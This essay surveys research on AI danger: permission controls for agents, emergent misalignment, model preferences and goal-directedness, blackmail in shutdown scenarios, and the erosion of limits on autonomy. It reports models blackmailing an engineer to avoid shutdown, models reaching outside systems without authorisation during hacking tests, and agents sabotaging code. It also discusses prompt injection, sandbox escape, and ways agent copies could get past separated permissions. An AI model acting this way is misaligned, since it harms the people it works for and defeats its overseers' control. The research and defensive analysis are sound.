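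In the framework, "capabilities" are actions that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. This differs from what developers mean by the word when they test a model, because the same model can have different "capabilities" in different products. "Actions" is a clearer name. The framework lists thirteen kinds, including planning, delegating to other agents, running code, making business transactions and sending official communications.

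Khoo and colleagues prefer actions to tools as the unit of analysis because several search services allow the same action, while one connection to the code-hosting site GitHub allows many actions. Separate rules for every tool would also soon go out of date.

For each component, design feature and action, the organisation considers how the agent could fail by itself, an outsider could manipulate it, or a tool could malfunction, and what harm would follow. For example, an agent that searches the web might read a page with hidden instructions and obey them, an attack known as prompt injection. The organisation enters this in a risk register and attaches technical controls that make the failure rarer or limit the damage. The controls have three levels of importance, and those at the first level are compulsory.

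Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping the register manageable by including only risks that research or real cases support. This leaves out dangers nobody has yet encountered, as developers' lists of dangerous capabilities also do. They also say that systems with more of these actions are inherently riskier, but this is only a rough guide, because permission to spend money may matter more than five ways of reading files.

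### One model in three deployments

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses the same model as a chat assistant, as a coding agent in a sandbox, and as an agent that handles email and payments. Over a year, fraudsters posing as suppliers send the firm 200 emails, each demanding €20,000. The model mistakes 1% of them, or two emails, for genuine invoices. These numbers are invented.

| Deployment | Affordances | Permissions | Expected loss from fraud |
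|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | A text window | Advise the employee who pastes in an email | €4,000 |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | A copy of the invoicing software, with the same emails as test data, and no internet | Run any code inside the sandbox | €0 |
| Agent with payments and email | The firm's inbox and bank account | Pay invoices and answer suppliers without approval | €40,000 |

The chat assistant can do harm only if the employee follows its advice. If she catches nine mistakes in ten, the firm can expect to lose €4,000 instead of €40,000. The coding agent makes the same two mistakes but has no connection to the bank. The sandbox confines the effects of any code it runs, even though running arbitrary code sounds more alarming than answering email. Its main danger is faulty code that the firm later copies into its live system, so the firm should concentrate on checking that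 code.

With the third agent, both mistakes lead to payments. It can also write to suppliers in the firm's name and forward private messages, which the other two can't do. Telling the model to be careful might help a little, but the agent would keep those permissions. A better control would require an employee to approve every payment to a new account, while still letting the agent pay regular suppliers by itself. If she again catches nine mistakes in ten, the expected loss falls to €4,000. If she has to approve so many payments that she catches only half the mistakes, it rises to €20,000.

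### How the setting changes behaviour

A deployment can also change how a model behaves, whereas the example assumes that the model makes the same share of mistakes everywhere. Khoo and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found agents more prone to unsafe behaviour than the language models they were built on. One possible reason is that models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in conversation, and may not recognise the same harm in a series of clicks and commands. But an agent differs from a chatbot in its instructions, memory and tools, so simply comparing the two doesn't show which difference is responsible.

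Khoo and colleagues point out that the overall risk also depends partly on how the agents in a system are connected. One agent may pass on wrong information that the others fail to correct, causing further errors.

Both points favour judging whole systems. A firm that tested one agent thoroughly and then deployed ten copies as a team would not have tested the system it deployed. Deployment can affect inclination as well as opportunity. The model still matters, though, since Astra refused more often than its predecessor did.

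### Pressure to widen access

The most serious objection is that a sufficiently capable system could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. It might find a flaw in the software that enforces its permissions, or persuade an employee to grant new ones. If instrumental convergence holds, it would also have a reason to try. The AI Futures Project therefore considers control without alignment suitable mainly for systems near human level. Its forecasters compare the problem to computer security, where a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Organisations that face such agencies also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

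Kapoor and Narayanan's reply that the limits are external is partly convincing. Better reasoning doesn't by itself connect an agent to a bank, and someone or something outside the agent has to provide the connection. But many external limits are software, which agents can sometimes get past. The agents that compromised Hugging Face during a hacking test reached a system outside the test. Leaving out a connection is therefore usually safer than adding it and forbidding the agent to use it.

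The other route to access is through people. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount tests in which a model persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. Even if the prediction is right, it offers limited protection here, because an employee who grants an agent one more permission to save herself an afternoon's work may be acting in her own interest.

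Access can grow in this way without any deception. Stix and colleagues concede that tight restrictions make an agent less useful, and expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen them as systems improve. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if it malfunctioned or turned out to be misaligned. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual loss of control, in which people delegate more and more authority until they have no realistic way to take it back. People can delegate without reaching that point if they keep the right to overrule the systems and some means of replacing them.

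A partial reply is that useful work may require broad access without one agent holding all of it. The wholesaler could have one agent read invoices, another prepare payments and a third check them, just as many firms have different employees order goods and pay for them. A fraudulent email would then have to get past several agents with narrow permissions. But one agent's mistake could mislead the next, so the wholesaler would have to test the agents together as well as individually. Separation works best against accidents and outside attackers. If the agents are copies of one model with a harmful goal of its own, they may cooperate to get around the division, so the limits would have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

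## Do more capable systems acquire dangerous goals?

The four views of AI danger differ first in their predictions of how likely models are to acquire harmful goals of their own.

If the danger lies in intelligence itself, training on harder tasks should give models stronger and more consistent goals, including unintended ones, which developers should find harder to remove as models improve. If the danger lies in goals and autonomy, a model's goals should depend mainly on how its developers trained it, so two equally capable models could have very different goals. According to the views that stress particular capabilities or access, a model could be dangerous without having goals. Evidence that capable models mostly fail erratically, rather than by pursuing a goal, would support these views.

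Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking doesn't show which of these predictions is correct, because it weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Experiments are more informative. Some change a model's behaviour while leaving its skill almost the same, and others compare models of different ability.

### Same skill, different behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, in which it expressed a willingness to kill people and talked about taking over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

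Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. The models completed 240 neutrally worded sentences, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would make the person beg for their life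 and then shoot them.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Across all 13 models, size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67. This gives the intelligence view some support, since larger models may draw broader lessons from narrow training. But the evidence is weak because it covers only 13 models and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The models also became misaligned only after someone trained them on bad data.

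The most useful result comes from copies of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein saved during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before any misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 steps and still behaved like its counterpart trained on secure code. By the end, its propensities had changed a great deal and it scored about three points worse than that counterpart on the ten-point scale, though its skill at the task had hardly changed. Skill and misalignment were harder to separate in two of the seven affected runs, where avoiding misalignment meant stopping at 75% or 87% of the skill.

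Training data matter as well as model size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A slightly older Llama model of the same size had shown misalignment in only one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs with insecure code.

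*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves less on questions that are further from its training data. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona, because such a model should misbehave about as much on one topic as on another. The paper measured how similarly the original model represented each test question and the fine-tuning examples, and used this to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, greater distance went with less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models told to act evil did not show this pattern. Rewriting the same content in a different format, for example turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half.

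These findings suggest that the models learned a habit that spreads to similar situations, which is less alarming than a general wish to do harm. But Li and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the effect may spread further in the much larger models where Schreiber and Goldstein found it most consistently. Most of this evidence also consists of models' answers to questions. Writing about taking over the world shows that a model has a propensity to write such things, but doesn't establish that it organises its behaviour around achieving a takeover.

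### Training the bad behaviour out

Training can also improve behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten failures in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip and built on whatever worked.

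A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. Raising honest answers from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve results on even one test scored zero overall. For each failure, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

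Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at school mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check could miss small losses, as well as damage to other skills, such as programming or long tasks with tools. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can improve a lot with little loss of measured ability, but it does not show that no ability is lost.

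A separate trial involved a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, which was slightly less capable, produced the training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, after full alignment training, scored 72%.

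These results favour the view that goals and propensities depend on training, but they are weaker evidence about goals that nobody has thought to test for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because behaving well can also serve a misaligned objective.

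### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

The best-known evidence that something like goals grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then tested whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking:

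$$\Pr(\text{A chosen over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

Here A and B are two outcomes. Each has an average value m to the model and a variance v, which measures how much that value varies from one question to the next. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If A is worth one unit more than B on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

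The fit improved as models became more capable. Their choices also contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, the largest models named the outcome they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

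Some of these preferences match the worry about instrumental convergence. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had changed the models' preferences, especially when the change was large. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes. Other results don't fit that worry, since larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, and their liking for other kinds of power showed no trend with capability.

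A model can also state a preference without acting on it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore required 20 models to carry out the tasks the models chose. The more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The preferences were mostly mild. Models avoided long stretches of tedious work such as alphabetical sorting, and preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product. But they also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and this preference could do harm in ordinary use.

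In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that a good fit to a fixed list shows much. A model that chooses a clean river over a new museum should also choose an even cleaner river over the same museum. To test this, they took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

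Coherence did not rise steadily with size across three GPT-5.4 models. The largest passed 41.3% of the comparisons, while the mid-sized Mini passed 54.1% and the smallest, Nano, passed 25.3%. Reasoning before answering raised all three scores, to 58.6% for the largest model, 74.3% for Mini and 58.2% for Nano.

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, but it can also be too easy because a model that never chooses the outcome passes. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how coherent a model is overall. They do show that a model's choices can fit a neat ranking on one list yet fail to extend sensibly to slightly altered outcomes.

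### Do models work towards what they prefer?

A model's coherent ranking of outcomes becomes a goal that matters for risk only if the model organises its behaviour around it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models did this. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near the top or the bottom of the model's own ranking. A panel of other models picked the better entry in each pair without seeing which outcomes were at stake.

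Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the instructions to check whether the models could do better work and whether the judges would notice.

| Change in the instructions | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks highly | A prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
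| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The plausible range for the first result is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the effect of a preferred prize was indistinguishable from chance. The models' rankings were coherent and predicted about 94% of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had held back for checking. The models could also produce better work when asked, but offering a prize they ranked highly didn't lead them to do so.

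This is strong evidence against treating every preference as a motive. Outcomes may still matter to models in some cases, since the quality of their work fell when the prize was a donation to a harmful cause, although training to refuse harmful requests may explain that drop. The experiment also didn't give the models a direct way to bring about the outcomes they preferred. A model that can pursue an outcome itself may behave differently from one that is promised a donation for its writing.

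### Erratic failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. If a capable model fails because it pursues the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same direction each time. If it fails because it loses track of what it is doing, repeated attempts should go wrong in different ways. They measured this with a standard way of dividing up error:

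$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

If an archer's arrows all land 10 cm to the left of the target, all the error is bias and the incoherence is 0. If half land 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right, the average is on target, so all the error is variance and the incoherence is 1. If half land 10 cm to the left and half hit the target, the arrows land 5 cm to the left on average. Bias squared and variance are then both 25 cm², so the incoherence is 0.5.

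Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. Harder questions explain part of this, because models reason longer about them. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

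As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that the larger models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

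Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is plausible for the failures they measured, but incoherence is only the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. For example, if a larger model cuts its squared bias from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

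The tasks also had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think the training had taught the models to aim at something else. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training that rewards the wrong thing, the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Hägele and colleagues expect bias from a badly specified objective to dominate in that case, as capable models get better at pursuing whatever the training rewarded.

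Hägele and colleagues' results don't really conflict with *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices between outcomes were consistent with one another, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether repeated attempts at one task went wrong in the same way. A model can have consistent preferences and still fail at a task in a different way each time. Such a model would be bad at a takeover that required thousands of correct steps, but it could still do harm with a single step, such as leaking a password.

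Erratic behaviour may not provide lasting protection either. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in o4-mini's answers, and larger reasoning budgets made most models slightly more consistent. Customers want agents that finish long jobs reliably, so developers have good reason to look for more such methods, which would also help an agent pursue a harmful goal more reliably.

### Goal-directedness as a separate quantity

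A model can have a clear goal and the skill to reach it, and still not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve the goal they are given:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

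In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block was noisy, but the model could repeat measurements as often as it liked to get a better estimate. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm and the model would reach 18 cm using its full ability. If it builds a tower of 17 cm, it has gained two of the possible three centimetres, so its goal-directedness is two thirds.

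To estimate what a model could do at its best, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately. They asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. A model that measures badly can therefore still get a perfect score for goal-directedness if it does as well as the simulated builder.

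Most of the eight models fell short. All of them took fewer measurements when making the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Encouragement such as "really go for it" improved results but did not eliminate the shortfall.

Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement someone else had specified, but when it also had to plan the arrangement, it did no better than models that were worse at building. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property.

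The study tested models from 2025 or earlier in a toy world, with at most five blocks in the main tasks. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, because those they tried often invented the results of their own actions. Developers have since trained agents to persist with much longer tasks, so today's models may fall short by less. The study also measured only how hard models work towards the goal in their instructions. Users mostly want more effort towards that goal, but it makes an agent more dangerous if the goal is harmful or nobody has ruled out harmful ways of reaching it.

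### Harmful acts when goals conflict

In its 2025 research on "agentic misalignment", Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas that gave them a reason to do harm. Some took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model released from Haiku 4.5 up to the post's publication in May 2026 had a rate of zero.

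Claude's general ability rose over the same period, so a simple link between capability and dangerous goals would predict the opposite. The change came from training. Anthropic settled on examples in which a user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, instead of only teaching the models the right answer to the test scenarios. The training carried over to the model's own conduct, which is a good sign but doesn't show how far the effect extends.

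Critics object that the scenarios are contrived. The experimenters wrote a story in which blackmail was both available and useful, so it is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would face such a choice. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the 96% and the later zero, so neither result can establish whether a model is dangerous or safe. The improved models may also have recognised the tests, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

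Newer evidence shows that the problem persists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. These case studies show that such failures happen, but not how often.

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. These cases weaken the claim that models overstep only in fictional scenarios. But a model that goes too far in a hacking test may be pursuing its assigned task too aggressively, rather than protecting itself or pursuing a goal of its own.

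### The experiment that would decide

So far the evidence fits the goals-and-autonomy view better than the claim that capability brings dangerous goals by itself. Small amounts of training have made models behave much better or much worse while barely changing their skill, and blackmail disappeared from Anthropic's tests as its models became more capable. The best evidence for the intelligence view is that models' preferences grow more coherent as capability increases, and that large models are more susceptible to bad training data. None of these experiments found a model that consistently pursued one unintended outcome across many different tasks. They couldn't rule one out either, because most of them involved short tasks and failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

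The most informative test would check whether good behaviour survives further training to succeed at tasks. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to produce unintended goals. Researchers could give the same alignment training to a series of increasingly capable models, then train each intensively on long, difficult projects. Afterwards they would give each model chances to gain money, access or protection from correction that its task didn't require.

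The intelligence view would gain the evidence it now lacks if unintended behaviour returned, increased with capability and aimed at the same outcomes across unrelated tasks. If the behaviour stayed rare at every level of capability under one training method but became common under another, that would support the goals-and-autonomy view's focus on training. If models caused more harm but with no consistent aim, restricting access would matter more than finding hidden goals.

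Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer that weaker models have reason to cooperate anyway. That may be true, but it would make their view almost impossible to test before it was too late. Experiments on weaker models can count against the view only if its defenders first predict how those models will behave.

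## Do limits on autonomy and capability hold?

People who sort AI systems into risk tiers by design assume that a system stays the way its designers left it. A chat assistant that only answers questions belongs in a lower tier than an agent that uses the same model, but the lower tier means little if the assistant's owner can turn it into the agent in an afternoon and would profit from it. People who think the danger comes from autonomy, specific capabilities or access are all relying on limits that last, while people who think it comes from intelligence expect the limits to fail as systems improve.

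### The argument that tools become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push developers from tools to agents. A tool, as in Karnofsky's proposal, gives answers and leaves people to act. Branwen uses "want" as a metaphor for two advantages of agents: they are worth more to their owners, and they learn better.

The economic advantage begins with what buyers are after. Drivers don't want excellent directions, they want to be at their destination. A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast the work can go. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

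$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the original time that the machine's part takes, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, p is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast machine would only double the overall speed.

Human oversight holds an AI agent back more as the agent improves. Suppose an agent needs two hours for a job and a person needs two more to review it. If the agent were ten times as fast, the total would fall from 4 hours to 2.2, and review would take up 91% of it. Without review, the job would take 12 minutes. At some point the person may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicks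 on the wrong square, decided more and more games from about 2007.

The second advantage is that a system learns faster if it chooses its own data. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose at which a drug works, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random doses would take roughly a thousand attempts, but ten are enough if each test is at the midpoint of the remaining range. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to hold back.

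The learning argument supports autonomy less than it seems to. Many of the "actions" on Branwen's list happen inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on or how long to keep calculating. Chat models choose what to concentrate on in every answer and are still tools in Karnofsky's sense. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nothing outside the game. In the drug example, a technician could run the ten tests that the system picks, much as people would run the experiments for Bengio's Scientist AI. This would keep the hundredfold reduction in tests but lose the speed. The case for systems that act in the world without supervision rests mainly on the economic argument.

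The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool may recommend being turned into an agent. The AI is itself an unusually effective resource, so when its owner asks for the best plan with the resources available, that plan may be to let the AI act. The owner can refuse, but would be turning down what looks like the best option.

### What happened between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 a chat model such as GPT-4 mostly wrote replies for people to read. A short program could turn the same model into an agent by carrying out the actions in its replies and reporting the results back to it. Models were poor agents at first. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows their accuracy on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rising from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, compared with about 72% for people.

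Products changed just as quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Companies released 24 of them, or gave them major agentic features, in 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity began in 2022 as question-answering products and later became agents.

The Index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly sat at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Perplexity ranged from level 2 for ordinary questions to level 5 for its "deep research" mode. Nearly all the agents used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so much of the difference came from the software around the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which introduced the five levels, treats autonomy as a design decision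 separate from capability. Developers can therefore choose a low level, but they can also raise it later without further training. On the business platform HubSpot, for instance, agents ask for approval by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and never ask.

The amount of work that agents can do unsupervised has also grown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model should complete half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (plausible range 5 to 66) for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving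 rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found the doubling time much more reliable than the horizons themselves, which could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

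Branwen was right about the direction. Companies removed the limit on autonomy themselves within about three years, without any system having to break out. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the commercial reason, that users want agents.

The record on learning is more mixed. The largest early gains came from models that predicted a fixed body of text, which is how a tool would learn. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved models at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that, in METR's update, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Human involvement is still useful in work like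 this.

### When it pays to keep a person in charge

Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The strength of that pressure depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a reviewer costs €200 per job and, in one job out of fifty, catches an error that would otherwise do €100,000 of damage. If the firm must pay for all the damage, the reviewer saves it an average of €2,000 per job, so it should keep the reviewer. If the law limits the firm's liability to €5,000 per error, the reviewer saves it only €100 per job, and the firm does better to drop the reviewer even though the agent makes the same errors.

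Firms sometimes reduce the autonomy they give AI systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of them let automated checks alone approve some changes to live software, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Two surveys a month apart are weak evidence, since different firms may have answered, but the drop at least counts against the idea that companies only move towards more autonomy. Liability has less effect where nobody can sue. Branwen's example is drone warfare, where he expected a shortage of pilots and competition with Russia and China to weaken the promise of human control.

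Drexler's reply that specialised tools will win on cost is also partly right. A biologist who uses AlphaFold to find the shape of a protein would gain little from a version that could also do unrelated tasks. The programs that made grandmasters redundant in advanced chess could only play chess. But a specialised tool can succeed commercially and still become one of the tools an agent uses, and that larger system can become general even though the tool stays narrow. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the same standard for connecting outside tools.

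### Three kinds of limit and how each one fails

The researchers and officials who met in Singapore would limit autonomy with sandboxes, generality with machine unlearning and intelligence with weaker models.

A sandbox works well against accidents. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, and inside a sandbox it could have deleted only a copy. But an agent confined to a copy can't repair the live system either, so its owner has a reason to give it access. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for only 9 of the 30 agents. A system good enough at hacking may also get out of a sandbox by itself, as in the Hugging Face incident.

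The Singapore group acknowledged that unlearning, which suppresses knowledge of a dangerous field, also prevents some legitimate uses, and that nobody has found a way to make it robust.

Using a weaker model is the simplest limit, and changing its settings won't make it brilliant. But better tools, context and feedback can still improve it. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report, describes a model whose score on 100 programming problems rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when only these were changed. Someone can also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking questions that a weak model will answer. The owner can always upgrade, too. A firm that chose last year's second-best model out of caution will probably want this year's second-best, which may be stronger than last year's best.

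### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also limit a model's generality by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team trained one model on unfiltered data and, for the others, removed text about biology that could be used for both research and weapons.

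A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. Under the strict filter, the team removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. Under a milder filter, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that stage's data was removed. This specialised classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model did.

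O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge without handling real hazards by using a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. To prevent such shortcuts, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions they scored much lower than the unfiltered model, though slightly higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a treatment after training that scrambles how a model processes harmful topics. The team found no loss in the filtered models' common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

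The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the models. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the treatments applied after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

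Filtering and unlearning differ mainly in whether the knowledge is still in the model. Methods applied after training tend to suppress knowledge without removing it, and a modest amount of further training, even for an innocent purpose, can restore it. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to restore, so an attacker has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be the hardest part, since the public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless facts. They also admit that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. An attacker who can retrain a model at all can usually keep training it for longer.

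Filtering also protects less once a model can look things up, as agents routinely do. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer in it. Circuit breaking helped against this, and the two methods together did better than either alone, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer could make use of the model's ability to draw on supplied text by giving vetted researchers a database that other users can't reach. This would give those researchers back much of the usefulness lost to filtering.

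Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for propensities. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a readiness to help with crime doesn't require precise facts. If they are right, filtering can remove some of the knowledge needed for a harmful act but does little to change a model's inclination. The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this added nothing to the filter's effect and often raised the models' scores on the test.

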